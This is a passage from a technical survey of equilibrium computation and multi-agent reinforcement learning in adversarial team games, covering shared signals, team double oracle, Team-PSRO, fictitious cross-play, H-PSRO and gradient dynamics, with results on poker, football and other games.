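Celli and colleagues tested STAC on the matching game with the opponent's labels swapped and a prize of 100, where the team can guarantee at most 25 without a signal and 50 with one. They measured the team's payoff against a best-responding opponent and compared STAC with methods that use no signal. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), in which each player learns a best response to the other players' average past behaviour, guaranteed the team close to 25 when the teammates pooled their rewards. With a multi-agent version of soft actor-critic, the teammates kept switching between "both left" and "both right", and the opponent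 could exploit either. STAC with two signals came close to 50.

In a second version, one of the two matches paid 50 and the other 100. Under the best correlated policy, the team aims for the smaller prize two-thirds of the time, which guarantees 33.3 on average. With two equally likely signals, each tied to one joint plan, the team can guarantee only 25, so Celli and colleagues supplied three. The teammates learned to aim for the smaller prize after two of the signals and the larger prize after the third, which is the TMECor.

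More signals allow finer mixtures. If the best policy mixes m joint plans, a team with S signals can round each plan's probability to a multiple of 1/S, which lowers its guarantee by at most m/S times the range of payoffs. This bound does not show that a learner will find the right plans.

The third test was three-player Leduc poker, which has a second round of betting and a public card. All actions are public. Teammates who based their policies on the history of play coordinated fairly well without a signal, but adding one still helped. STAC has no proof of convergence, and its clearest successes come from one-round games with only four joint plans.

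### Signal-mediated strategies

Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies*, split the task into two phases. First, the teammates share all their private information and play as a single player against the opponent, while the learner records the games. Supervised learning then turns these records into a strategy that the teammates can carry out separately. It trains one network per teammate and learns how often to send each signal, so the signals no longer have to be equally likely.

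Cacciamani and colleagues prove that the first phase of this method leads to a TMECor in games where teammates receive the same information about everything except each other's actions, such as the card game Goofspiel. In these games, a teammate who knows the drawn plan also knows what its partner will do, so sharing information during the first phase gives the team no advantage that it would lack in real play. They can compute the TMECor in polynomial time using an equivalent two-player game.

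The guarantee no longer applies when teammates hold different private cards. The team whose play was recorded can base its actions on both hands, but a signal drawn before the deal gives neither partner any information about the other's cards. In experiments, Cacciamani and colleagues reached coordinated equilibria in small coordination games where earlier learning methods had failed, and they also tested a patrolling game on a grid. Team-PSRO, covered in the next section, instead obtains correlation by mixing whole joint policies that it trained one after another.

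### A coordinator who sees only what all teammates know

Exact methods turn the team into one player whose memory is at least as good as a real player's. Farina and colleagues do this by making the random draw part of the game. The team's first move, which the opponent does not see, is to select a complete plan for one teammate. The other teammate knows this plan and faces the opponent in a two-player game. The drawback is that the first move has one option for every possible plan, or up to 4,096 in three-card Kuhn poker.

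Carminati and colleagues break the choice into smaller steps by using a coordinator, who in poker would see the bets but none of the private cards. Because the right action depends on a teammate's card, the coordinator issues a prescription, such as "bet with a king, otherwise check", and the teammate follows the part that applies. If the teammate checks, the coordinator concludes that the teammate does not hold a king. It then removes the deals that gave the teammate a king from its belief, the set of situations that are still possible.

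The teammates do not need to communicate during play. Before the game, they draw a complete strategy for the coordinator, and each then works out the coordinator's instructions privately.

The coordinator uses only information that all teammates have and will keep, so it never forgets anything. Carminati and colleagues prove that the resulting "belief game" is equivalent to the original if players always know how many moves have been made. Standard two-player methods can therefore solve the belief game. One such method is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which repeatedly shifts each decision towards the actions that would have done better in the past. The construction also works when both sides are teams.

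The difficulty is now the number of prescriptions. If a teammate could hold any of six cards and has two actions, there are 2⁶ = 64 prescriptions for a single move. Carminati and colleagues measure this with an information complexity k, which is larger when each teammate knows more that the others don't. If a game has at most b actions per move and is d moves deep, the belief game can have up to b^(d(2k+1)) nodes.

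Much of that tree is repetition, because play continues in the same way from a given belief however the team arrived at it. The team belief DAG (a directed acyclic graph, or a network of one-way links without loops) merges such points. It has at most

|H|(b + 1)^(k+1)

links per team, where |H| is the number of nodes in the original game. The depth no longer appears in the exponent. For eight-card Kuhn poker with three players, the belief game has 618 million nodes and the team's graph has 15.6 million links.

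The table compares CFR on these graphs with column generation, a method that adds one joint plan at a time and so never builds the full set. In every game, two players team up against one. The times are for reaching the tighter of the two accuracy levels tested, and the CFR times include building the graphs.

| Game | Nodes | k | CFR on the belief graphs | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
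| Kuhn poker, 8 cards | 8,401 | 16 | 1 min 38 s | 0.3 s |
| Kuhn poker, 12 cards | 33,001 | 24 | Out of memory | 1.4 s |
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks, 3 suits | 98,606 | 10 | 21 s | 28 min |
| Liar's Dice, four-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | 2 min 31 s | 3 h 19 min |
| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, up to 5 bets per round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 43 s | Over 6 h |

CFR's performance depends less on the size of the game than on how much private information the teammates have. CFR solved a game with 1.3 million nodes in under a minute but ran out of memory on one with 33,001 nodes. Carminati and colleagues also solved a three-against-three version of Liar's Dice in about 15 seconds. In four-player Texas hold'em with two teams of two, their upper bound on k is 2,652, which is far smaller than the number of possible histories. But k is an exponent, so the full graph is too large to build.

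### When the signal is missing or the opponent can see it

A team that cannot share any randomness can still guarantee its TME value. In one-round games without negative payoffs, Basilico and colleagues' bound limits how far the TME value can fall below the TMECor value.

A signal shared by only some teammates can still help. *Dicey Games* (2026) studies this case with "dice" that particular groups of players share and the opponent cannot see. In one example, three teammates win if they all pick the same side of a coin as the opponent. They can guarantee a 1/8 chance of winning with separate dice, 1/4 if two of them share a die, and 1/2 if all three do.

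The signal also has to be secret. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) lets agents coordinate through public information such as the time or date, in a setting without an opposing team. An opponent can read a clock too, and will choose the most damaging reply to each signal. The team's guarantee is then

Σ P(ξ) φ(x_ξ), summed over the signals,

which is an average of worst-case values of independent policies and so cannot exceed the TME value. In the matching game, a team that follows a public coin earns 0, but it can ignore the coin and still guarantee 1/4. If the opponent sees the coin only with probability λ, following it earns (1 − λ)/2, which is better than tossing separate coins as long as λ is below 1/2.

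Opponents can also work out a secret signal from the way the team plays. Suppose the matching game repeats, the opponent sees the result of each round, and one of S signals fixes the teammates' common number for every round in advance. An opponent who knows what the signals mean can always pick the number that most of the remaining signals prescribe. Each team win rules out at least half of those signals, so the team wins at most log₂ S rounds. With eight signals, the team can win at most three rounds, however long the game lasts. Teammates who flip separate fair coins each round win more than three on average once there are more than 12 rounds.

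The teammates need a new secret coin toss for each round to keep winning half of them. They can make all the tosses before play and memorise the results, but a game of T rounds then has 2^T possible signals. A method such as STAC keeps one of a few signals for a whole episode, so an opponent who adapts during play could exploit it in long games.

### Teammates with different rewards

All of this assumes that teammates have no reason to disobey the plan. Zhang (2026), in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, considers teams whose members face a common opponent but receive different rewards. The main example is the game of chicken, in which each teammate can dare or yield. The opponent has one action that is always better for it than the other, and when it takes that action, the teammates earn:

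| | Teammate 2 dares | Teammate 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate 1 dares | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| Teammate 1 yields | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

The teammates earn the highest total, 12, when both yield, and this would be the solution if they split their rewards equally. With separate rewards, each would rather dare and earn 7 while the other yields. If both dare, they earn nothing.

In a co-opetition equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action and privately tells each teammate only its own part. No teammate can gain by disobeying, given the opponent's strategy, and the opponent's strategy is a best response to the team's. In the example, the mediator can tell both teammates to yield with probability 1/2, only the first to dare with probability 1/4, and only the second to dare with probability 1/4. A teammate told to yield knows its partner is yielding with probability 2/3, so it expects a payoff of 14/3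 whether it obeys or dares. The team earns 10.5 in total on average.

Each teammate must see only their own part of the draw here. If both saw all of it, each would dare whenever both were supposed to yield. A signal that the whole team sees can only switch between Nash equilibria of the chicken game, the best of which gives a total of 28/3, or about 9.3.

Zhang compares the total of 10.5 with a total of 0 for a team that ignores the differences in reward. The total is 0 only if both teammates disobey at the same time. If only one does, it is 9, so a team may usually lose much less by ignoring the differences than it does in this example.

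Every Nash equilibrium is also a co-opetition equilibrium, so one always exists, but it may be a poor one, such as the trap in the matching game where everybody picks 1. Finding the best co-opetition equilibrium for the team is NP-hard in general. The problem becomes a linear program if each teammate's gain from any deviation is a fixed positive multiple of the team's gain, for example when every teammate receives a fixed share of the team's reward. The best co-opetition equilibrium is then the TMECor. For other rewards, Zhang knows of no multi-agent learning algorithm that finds a co-opetition equilibrium.

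## Can a team reach equilibrium by training against a growing set of fixed opponents?

A secret shared signal turns a team game into a two-player zero-sum game, but each side usually has far too many joint plans to list. An equilibrium may need only a few of them. In three-card Kuhn poker, 25 of the team's 17 million joint plans are enough. Team double oracle searches for such a small set. It starts with one joint plan per side and adds another only if it does better against the opposing side's current mixture of plans. That mixture stays fixed while a side looks for its next plan, so the search is a cooperative problem.

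### Team double oracle

McMahan and colleagues proposed double oracle for two-player zero-sum games in 2003, and *Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games* extends it to two teams. The extension works because, as Carminati and colleagues put it, a TMECor is a Nash equilibrium between two coordinators, each of whom plays on behalf of a whole team. Each side keeps a set of joint plans, and every round has four steps:

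1. Calculate the payoff for every pairing of a plan from one set with a plan from the other.
2. Solve this small two-player game. The solution gives each side a mixture, which is a probability for each plan in its set.
3. For each side, find a team best response to the other side's mixture, searching all the joint plans in the full game.
4. Stop if neither best response does better than the current mixture. Otherwise, add the best responses to the sets and start the next round.

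In the matching game, suppose the team's only plan is for both teammates to pick 0, written (0,0), and the opponent's only plan is to pick 0.

| Round | Team's plans | Opponent's plans | Solution of the small game | Team's best response | Opponent's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0) | 0 | Team earns 0 | (1,1), team earns 1 | 0, team earns 0 |
| 2 | (0,0), (1,1) | 0 | Team plays (1,1) and earns 1 | (1,1), team earns 1 | 1, team earns 0 |
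| 3 | (0,0), (1,1) | 0, 1 | Both sides mix equally, team earns 1/2 | Team earns 1/2 | Team earns 1/2 |

In round 3, neither side can improve, so the algorithm stops at the TMECor. It never adds the plans in which the teammates pick different numbers.

The teammates have to draw a plan from the final mixture together. If each tossed a separate coin to choose 0 or 1, they would match only half the time and earn 1/4. That equals the value of the TME in this game, but separate draws can also do worse than the TME. In a variant where a win with two 0s pays 2 and a win with two 1s pays 1, the best correlated policy plays (1,1) with probability 2/3 and guarantees 2/3. Teammates who each picked 1 with probability 2/3 separately would guarantee only 2 × (1/3)² = 2/9 (about 0.222), compared with 0.343 at the TME. Double oracle is therefore a method for finding a TMECor, and a team without a shared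 signal cannot simply use the mixture it returns.

### Why it stops at an equilibrium

Let μ and y be the two sides' mixtures in some round, and v the value of the small game. Let U be the most that any joint plan earns against y, and L the least that μ earns against any opposing plan. Then

L ≤ v ≤ U,

and U − L is the exploitability of the two mixtures. The value of the full game also lies between L and U, because the team can guarantee L by playing μ and the opposing side can hold it to U by playing y.

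If U = v = L, neither side can gain by changing its policy, so the mixtures are a TMECor. If U is above v, the team's best response must be a new plan, because every plan already in its set earns at most v against y. Similarly, if L is below v, the opposing side's best response must be new. Each round therefore either adds a plan or ends the search, and the search must end because a finite game has finitely many joint plans.

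Under this proof, the algorithm could take as many rounds as there are joint plans. McAleer and colleagues note that some games require every plan, and in 2023 they knew of no general rate of convergence. But the algorithm produces U and L in every round, so a user can stop early and know how far the mixtures are from equilibrium.

Each round can also be slow, because the team's best response is itself a hard problem when teammates have private information. For small games, McAleer and colleagues solve it with an integer program, a linear program whose variables must be whole numbers. The team can reach a given ending of the game only if both teammates' plans allow it. If a₁ and a₂ are 1 for plans that allow the ending and 0 for plans that do not, the program needs the product a₁a₂, which is not linear. It replaces the product with a variable z that must be 0 or 1 and satisfy

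z ≤ a₁, z ≤ a₂ and z ≥ a₁ + a₂ − 1.

These conditions force z to equal the product, at a cost of one extra variable per ending.

### Team-PSRO

In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues adapted double oracle to large two-player games by training best responses with reinforcement learning, a method they called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Team-PSRO does the same for teams. Its sets contain trained joint policies instead of plans, and it estimates the payoff table by having these policies play each other. In every round, MAPPO trains a new joint policy for each team against opponents drawn from the other team's mixture. Teammates share one policy network.

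Within each joint policy, the teammates act separately. Their actions are correlated because a single draw picks the joint policy for the whole team. In STAC, teammates have to learn what each signal means, whereas here the signal is the number of a joint policy they have already trained together.

Training a best response takes much longer than playing a few test games, so Team-PSRO Mix-and-Match also considers line-ups that combine players from different rounds, such as a defender from round 3 with an attacker from round 5. The convergence proof still applies to the exact version because the stopping rule is unchanged. But the number of line-ups grows quickly. Ten joint policies for a team of four give 10⁴ = 10,000 line-ups, and a payoff table for two such teams would have 100 million entries. In football, McAleer and colleagues added only two randomly assembled line-ups per round.

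### When the best responses are weak

A learned best response may earn less than the true one. Suppose the team's learned response earns U′ against y, and the opposing side's learned response holds μ to L′. Then U′ ≤ U and L′ ≥ L, so

U′ − L′ ≤ U − L.

McAleer and colleagues call the left-hand side approximate exploitability. It is a lower bound on the true exploitability, so a high value proves that a policy is exploitable, but a low one may only mean that the learner failed to find the weakness. If both learned responses are within ε of optimal, the true exploitability is at most U′ − L′ + 2ε, but in a large game ε is usually impossible to know.

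This can fail in the first round of the matching game. Everyone picks 0, and the team looks for a best response to an opponent who always picks 0. If training continues from the current policy, a teammate who tries 1 alone only breaks the match, so neither teammate has a reason to change. The learned response earns 0 and the opponent cannot improve either, so the algorithm stops with a measured exploitability of 0, although the true exploitability is 1.

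Training each best response from scratch solves the problem in this game. Against an opponent who always picks 0, the team earns p₁p₂, so each teammate gains by picking 1 more often as long as its partner sometimes picks 1. In other games, a team that starts from random policies can still get stuck in a poor joint policy, even against a fixed opponent.

### Poker, dice and football

McAleer and colleagues tested the exact algorithm on two small games with two players per team. Kuhn poker with 13 ranks has 566,280 possible endings, and a version of Liar's Dice that uses coins has 4,080. They compared double oracle with fictitious team play, which responds to the opposing team's average past behaviour. Both versions of double oracle reached lower exploitability for the same number of best responses, and mix-and-match needed the fewest. Mix-and-match took longer in real time, though, because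 best responses in these games are quick to compute, so needing fewer of them saved less time than calculating the extra payoffs took.

They describe these runs as converging to a TMECor, but also say that progress in Kuhn poker eventually "plateaus indefinitely", even with exact best responses. The termination proof rules out a permanent plateau for the exact algorithm, so the algorithm probably still had many plans to add. The experiment supports the claim that double oracle finds a good approximation quickly, but not that it reaches an exact equilibrium in reasonable time.

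The large test used Google Research Football, the simulator from earlier sections, with five players on each side. The learners controlled four of the five, and the built-in program controlled the goalkeeper. Each player had information about its own team, the ball and the three nearest opponents. All the methods used MAPPO with a shared network and trained for 1.5 billion steps, with three random seeds.

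Team-PSRO beat self-play on all three measures: Elo rating, average goal difference against the built-in opponents, and the result when two populations play each other, each using its own equilibrium mixture. Mix-and-match did even better. The ranking was the same when players had full information, and both methods beat two kinds of fictitious play. McAleer and colleagues did not estimate exploitability for football because a learned best response could be very inaccurate in such a complex game. The football results therefore show that Team-PSRO produces stronger teams than self-play for the same amount of training, but not how close those teams are to equilibrium.

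### Fictitious cross-play

Restarting every best response from scratch is expensive, because each new football team has to learn to pass and shoot again. But a team that continues from an old policy may stay in an old trap. Fictitious cross-play (FXP), from Xu and colleagues, divides the work between two kinds of policy:

- The **main policy** is never reset. By default, it plays a copy of itself in 20% of episodes. In the rest, it plays frozen copies of its past versions or policies from the counter-population.
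- The **counter-population** consists of policies trained to beat past versions of the main policy. Each one starts from scratch or from an early checkpoint and faces only frozen opponents.

At the end of each iteration, FXP freezes copies of the main policy and the new counter-policy and adds them to the lists of possible opponents. If the main policy has settled into a trap, a counter-policy that starts elsewhere may find the joint change that beats the main policy, which then has to learn to deal with that change.

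In large games, FXP chooses opponents by win rate. The main policy most often meets the opponents that beat it most. A counter-policy meets each opponent in proportion to

(its chance of winning) × (its chance of losing).

This score is 0.25 in an even match but 0.09 when one side wins 90% of the time, so a beginner mostly plays opponents of about its own strength.

Xu and colleagues support FXP with experiments but do not prove that it converges. They first tried it on the game in which everyone should pick 0, with three players per team. FXP reached the team Nash equilibrium after 85 steps, compared with 102 for PSRO with an equilibrium mixture and 561 for online double oracle, an online-learning variant of double oracle. After 1,000 steps, exploitability was still 0.31 for PSRO with equal weight on all past policies and above 1.4 for the self-play methods. In team rock-paper-scissors,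 FXP converged quickly, while the equal-weight version of PSRO circled the equilibrium and approached it slowly.

### Seek, attack or defend

Xu and colleagues designed a larger matrix game to test whether teams can discover a change that two players must make at once. Players can "seek" at different levels, and they earn the most when they all seek at the top level. If two players on a team attack, the other team loses its whole reward unless one of its members defends. Attackers and defenders earn nothing.

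With four players per team and a reward of 1 for each top-level seeker, the three most important joint plans have these payoffs:

| | Opponents all seek | Two opponents attack | One opponent defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seek | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Two attack, two seek | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| One defends, three seek | −1 | 1 | 0 |

This game is a form of rock-paper-scissors. In equilibrium, a team has everyone seek a quarter of the time, attacks a quarter of the time and defends half the time, as Xu and colleagues report. A team can get stuck with everyone seeking, because a player who attacks alone achieves nothing and gives up 1, even though two who attack together put their team 2 ahead.

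The self-play methods did not find the equilibrium and almost always fell into this trap. FXP and PSRO with an equilibrium mixture both found the equilibrium, and FXP needed far fewer steps. When each new PSRO policy continued from the last one, PSRO did about as badly as self-play. FXP took 523 steps when the main policy kept learning and 943 when it restarted each iteration (one caption in the paper reverses this). FXP reached the equilibrium when the share of self-play was 60% or less, but fell into the trap at 80%.

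### Gridworld battles and full football

In MAgent Battle, players fight on a grid. Each hit takes two health points, and a player dies after losing ten. Xu and colleagues used seven methods to train teams of three for 100 million frames. They then estimated exploitability by training a new MAPPO team for 20 million frames to beat each resulting team.

| Method | Estimated exploitability | Elo rating |
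|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 28.66 | 782 |
| Neural replicator dynamics | 26.72 | 1143 |
| PSRO, equal weights | 24.63 | 1495 |
| PSRO, equilibrium mixture | 22.54 | 1544 |
| Online double oracle | 21.76 | 1589 |
| Fictitious self-play | 21.21 | 1627 |
| FXP | 10.62 | 1832 |

Self-play teams stayed at the edge of the map and attacked anyone who approached. A player who advanced alone would have faced three opponents, so nobody did. FXP teams learned to wait and then attack together.

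The estimates are lower bounds, but the gap between 10.62 and 21.21 is large, and the Elo ratings are consistent with it. However, each PSRO policy had only five million frames to learn from scratch, a quarter of what the final exploiter received, so PSRO may have done badly because its best responses were weak. The result is therefore better evidence of efficiency on a fixed budget than of how well PSRO would do with longer training.

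Xu and colleagues also used FXP to train teams for full eleven-a-side football. FXP won over 94% of its games against both the hardest built-in opponent and TiKick, a team that had learned by imitation, and outscored them by at least 2.7 goals per game on average. FXP had not trained against the built-in opponents, yet its goal difference against the medium and hard ones was comparable to that of teams trained to beat them. Neither this test nor Team-PSRO's football test measured exploitability.

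### Does a shared network restrict the equilibrium?

Liu and colleagues argue that Team-PSRO cannot reach a TMECor in general because its teammates share a network. In their analysis, sharing forces teammates to follow the same policy, so Team-PSRO finds an equilibrium only among teams of identical players. An opposing team whose members can act differently from one another may exploit such a team.

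*Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* supports this argument with proofs and an example in which each team has two players, who each choose between a first and a second action. If all four players start with their first actions, the first team earns 1, but it would earn 4 if only its second player switched. Teammates with identical policies cannot reliably choose different actions, and Team-PSRO stopped at a pair of policies with an exploitability of about 2.95. The paper's method, H-PSRO, gives each teammate its own policy and reached an exploitability below 0.000001.

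The proofs define a shared policy as one that gives every teammate the same action probabilities. A network that also takes each player's identity as an input can give teammates different probabilities.

We can check this by running double oracle on the example with identities included. These are the payoffs to the first team for the joint actions that matter:

| | Opponents both choose their first action | Only opponent 1 changes |
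|---|---|---|
| Both teammates choose their first action | 1 | 3 |
| Only teammate 2 changes | 4 | 1 |

In round 1, the first team adds the change that earns 4. In round 2, the opposing team responds by changing its own first player's action, which cuts the payoff to 1. In round 3, the first team plays its original plan with probability 0.6, the opposing team plays its own with probability 0.4, and the payoff is 2.2. No other joint action helps either team, so the algorithm stops. The result is the TMECor that the paper gives for the game. Each best response required only one player to change, so even simple learners could have found it.

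The objection is therefore correct for one-round games where teammates receive identical inputs, such as team rock-paper-scissors. It is much weaker in games where their inputs differ. Players in football have different positions, and partners in poker hold different cards and act at different times. In the MAgent experiments by Xu and colleagues, each player's observation also included its identity. Sharing a network can still make training harder, but this does not limit which equilibria the network can represent.

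### S-PSRO

Liu and colleagues propose S-PSRO, which trains each best response by updating teammates one after another, using the advantage decomposition behind HAPPO. They compared it in MAgent with Team-PSRO and with a version of PSRO that learns one joint policy for the whole team. For each finished team, they trained several kinds of opponent to exploit it and also tested it against a random one. The columns show the estimated exploitability for each kind of opponent:

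| Players per team | Method | Sequential updates | One joint policy | Shared network | Independent learners | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | S-PSRO | 9.5 | 3.1 | 6.6 | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| 3 | Team-PSRO | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 3.1 | −0.6 |
| 3 | Joint PSRO | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 | −0.7 |
| 6 | S-PSRO | 20.2 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 7.0 | −4.6 |
| 6 | Team-PSRO | 23.9 | 18.4 | 13.6 | 14.8 | −3.0 |
| 6 | Joint PSRO | 13.4 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 6.3 | −5.4 |
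| 12 | S-PSRO | 13.0 | −1.2 | −2.1 | 0.4 | −7.7 |
| 12 | Team-PSRO | 28.2 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 16.1 | −4.7 |
| 12 | Joint PSRO | 16.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 7.4 | −5.0 |
| 16 | S-PSRO | 13.4 | −1.7 | −10.2 | −0.6 | −6.9 |
| 16 | Team-PSRO | 25.4 | −1.5 | −7.9 | 16.8 | −3.4 |
| 16 | Joint PSRO | 26.9 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 22.2 | −2.7 |

With three players, S-PSRO did worst against every trained opponent. With six, it beat Team-PSRO but lost to the joint policy. With twelve and sixteen, it had the lowest figures throughout.

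True exploitability is never negative, so the negative figures come from opponents that were far from a best response, including several trained opponents as well as the random one. Against the sixteen-player S-PSRO team, opponents with a shared network scored −10.2, while sequentially trained opponents scored 13.4. The most informative figure for each team is the highest in its row, which always comes from sequential training. By that measure, S-PSRO's exploitability was about half of Team-PSRO's in the two largest games. Even these estimates may be too low, because training a good exploiter also becomes harder as teams grow.

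Liu and colleagues also report that S-PSRO had lower exploitability than Team-PSRO in the seek-attack-defend game, and higher Elo ratings and goal differences in five-a-side football. The two methods differ in both the network and the order of updates, so this comparison does not show which difference helped. In football, S-PSRO also beat a version with separate networks and simultaneous updates, which suggests that the order of updates matters.

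### H-PSRO

H-PSRO combines separate policies with the same kind of sequential training. *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* proves that H-PSRO's final exploitability is no higher than Team-PSRO's. But the proof assumes that H-PSRO reaches a TMECor because separate policies can represent one. Sequential updates guarantee only a Nash equilibrium among the teammates, so H-PSRO can miss the team's best response and stop too early.

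The paper's MAgent results repeat the S-PSRO figures for teams of six, twelve and sixteen under the name H-PSRO, so they add no independent evidence. They also leave out the three-player games that S-PSRO lost. The paper does label the bracketed figures, which appear in both papers, as win rates. At sixteen players, sequentially trained opponents beat the S-PSRO team in 43% of games, the Team-PSRO team in 60% and the joint-policy team in 80%. S-PSRO's lead over Team-PSRO is therefore proportionally smaller in games won than in points.

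The new large-scale evidence comes from football and from StarCraft battles between teams with the same mix of units. H-PSRO did better than Team-PSRO in football, and the paper reports StarCraft exploitability of about zero for H-PSRO and much higher values for Team-PSRO. The paper's project page also lists how often each team beat opponents trained with three cooperative methods, including the multi-agent transformer (MAT), which generates the teammates' actions one after another:

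| Units per team | Method | Wins against MAT | Wins against HAPPO | Wins against MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | H-PSRO | 34% | 56% | 98% |
| 5 | Team-PSRO | 7% | 7% | 100% |
| 8 | H-PSRO | 89% | 72% | 99% |
| 8 | Team-PSRO | 18% | 1% | 100% |
| 10 | H-PSRO | 59% | 85% | 100% |
| 10 | Team-PSRO | 20% | 10% | 95% |

H-PSRO was clearly better than Team-PSRO against MAT and HAPPO, but its 34% win rate against MAT is hard to reconcile with an exploitability of about zero. The two sides have identical units, so a team in equilibrium should win at least as often as it loses. The H-PSRO team therefore had a weakness against MAT that the exploitability estimate did not capture, unless about a third of the battles were draws or the training reward differed substantially from winning.

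### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent projects train robots and drones against growing sets of opponents, often without computing an equilibrium mixture. In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025), attackers and defenders take turns training with MAPPO against a pool of frozen opponents. The first defenders move randomly or chase the ball. When the learning side's win and draw rates reach a set threshold, a copy of its policy joins the pool and the other side starts training. Each side samples opponents uniformly from the pool, so this is a form of fictitious self-play, and the final policies need not be in equilibrium.

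*VolleyBots* (2025) uses self-play, fictitious self-play and PSRO for drone volleyball. In its fictitious self-play, each new policy starts from the last one, which saves time but carries the risk that Xu and colleagues found in their matrix games. The paper estimates exploitability by training an additional agent.

Aggarwal and How keep the growing sets but choose the mixture in each round by minimising regret over possible flag locations. With this objective, the small game is no longer a linear program, so they solve an easier approximation called a semidefinite relaxation.

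*UC-PSRO* (Jiang, 2026) reports a less successful application. A team of 25 simulated drones had to reach a target defended by six opposing units, of which only the three mobile ones learned. MAPPO trained against a scripted opponent succeeded in 27% of missions, or 35% if training included random communication failures. The full PSRO method, which also had to handle changing mission priorities, never succeeded under the same test conditions and showed no clear advantage in exploitability.

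PSRO may not have caused the low success rate, because adding the changing priorities to MAPPO without PSRO also reduced the success rate to zero. Training time is another likely cause. PSRO had eight rounds of 80 updates per side, while MAPPO had 600 updates for a single policy. Each PSRO policy therefore had less than a seventh of the training, and double oracle's guarantee depends on good best responses. The exploitability estimates were close to zero for both methods, but they are hard to interpret because a team that almost never completes its mission leaves its opponents little to gain.

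## What happens when both teams learn at the same time?

Double oracle trains each new policy against frozen opponents. In plain self-play, both teams update after every batch of games, so the reward function r_y and the transition rule P_y keep changing while the first team is still learning them. If both sides take a small gradient step of size η, the team's return changes by about

η(G_x² − G_y²),

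where G_x and G_y are the lengths of the two sides' gradients. The first term is the team's gain and the second is what the opponents take back. Small steps therefore no longer guarantee that the return never falls.

Suppose both teammates in the matching game pick 1 with probability 0.6 and the opponent tosses a fair coin. One step of size 0.1 would raise the team's payoff from 0.260 to 0.262 if the opponent stood still. The opponent takes its own step at the same moment, and the payoff falls to 0.258. If all three continue in this way, the swings grow:

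| Step | Each teammate's probability of picking 1 | Opponent's probability of picking 1 | Team's payoff | Worst-case value φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At step 31 all three players always pick 0, and they stay there because this is one of the game's bad equilibria. The team's payoff looked best shortly before the collapse, when φ was already close to zero. IPGMax avoids these swings by having the opponent respond fully before the team takes each small step.

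### A game that defeats four gradient methods

Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2023), in *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games*, which they first posted in 2021, study a version of matching pennies with two players on each side. Everyone picks heads or tails, and the first team earns:

| | Opponents both pick heads | Opponents differ | Opponents both pick tails |
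|---|---|---|---|
| Both pick heads | 1 | ω | −1 |
| Teammates differ | −ω | 0 | −ω |
| Both pick tails | −1 | ω | 1 |

For any ω between 0 and 1, the only Nash equilibrium is for all four players to toss separate fair coins. To see why learners leave it, let a₁ and a₂ be how far the teammates' probabilities of heads are above 1/2, and b₁ and b₂ the same for the opponents. The first team's expected payoff is then

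(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) + 2ω(a₁a₂ − b₁b₂).

The first product is ordinary matching pennies between the teams. One team wants to match and the other to mismatch, so gradient steps move them in circles around the equilibrium. The second part rewards teammates for leaning the same way, which pushes them outwards. With very small steps and ω = 0.5, each full circle multiplies the players' distance from equilibrium by about 23, until they reach the limits of 0 and 1.

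Kalogiannis and colleagues prove that four common methods fail on this game. In gradient descent-ascent, each side follows its own gradient. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent also uses the previous gradient to predict the next one, and optimistic multiplicative weights does the same while rescaling probabilities. Extragradient takes a trial step and then uses the gradient at that point. From a random starting point, each method converges with probability zero. In general min-max problems, finding even a local equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which makes a fast method unlikely, but on this game the four methods fail however long they run.

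The last three methods were promising because they dampen circling, the only obstacle in ordinary matching pennies, but they do not remove the outward push. The theorem requires small steps, below ω/2 for extragradient. With ω = 0.1 and steps of 0.3, which are above that limit, the payoffs above imply that extragradient converges from nearby starting points because its damping outweighs the weak push.

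Gradient descent-ascent also fails in many other games. Suppose every player in a Nash equilibrium uses every action with positive probability. If forcing one player to a single action would make a teammate prefer one action to another, gradient descent-ascent with small steps almost never converges to that equilibrium. The fair coins in the matching game are such an equilibrium, because a player whose teammate always picks 1 prefers to pick 1 too.

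Averaging the policies over time does not make these methods reach a Nash equilibrium either, although it works for many learning rules in two-player zero-sum games. Kalogiannis and colleagues tested a version of the game in which the stakes double when both teams are united and the first team picks heads. The average policies of all four methods settled at points that were not Nash equilibria.

### Steadying the players with a slow memory

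Their own method, KPV-GDA, adds a moving estimate θ of where the equilibrium lies. Write z for all the players' probabilities and g(z) for the direction in which each player's gradient points. In its simplest form, the method repeats

z ← z + η[g(z) + k(z − θ)]

θ ← θ + ηp(z − θ),

with k negative and p small and positive. The players feel a pull towards θ, while θ slowly follows them. When they come to rest, z equals θ and the pull disappears, so the method does not create false equilibria.

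The convergence theorem is local, which means that play has to start near the equilibrium. It also restricts k. Near an equilibrium, small deviations break down into patterns that each grow or shrink at some rate ρ while rotating at some speed σ. For every growing pattern, k must satisfy

ρ < −k < (ρ² + σ²)/ρ.

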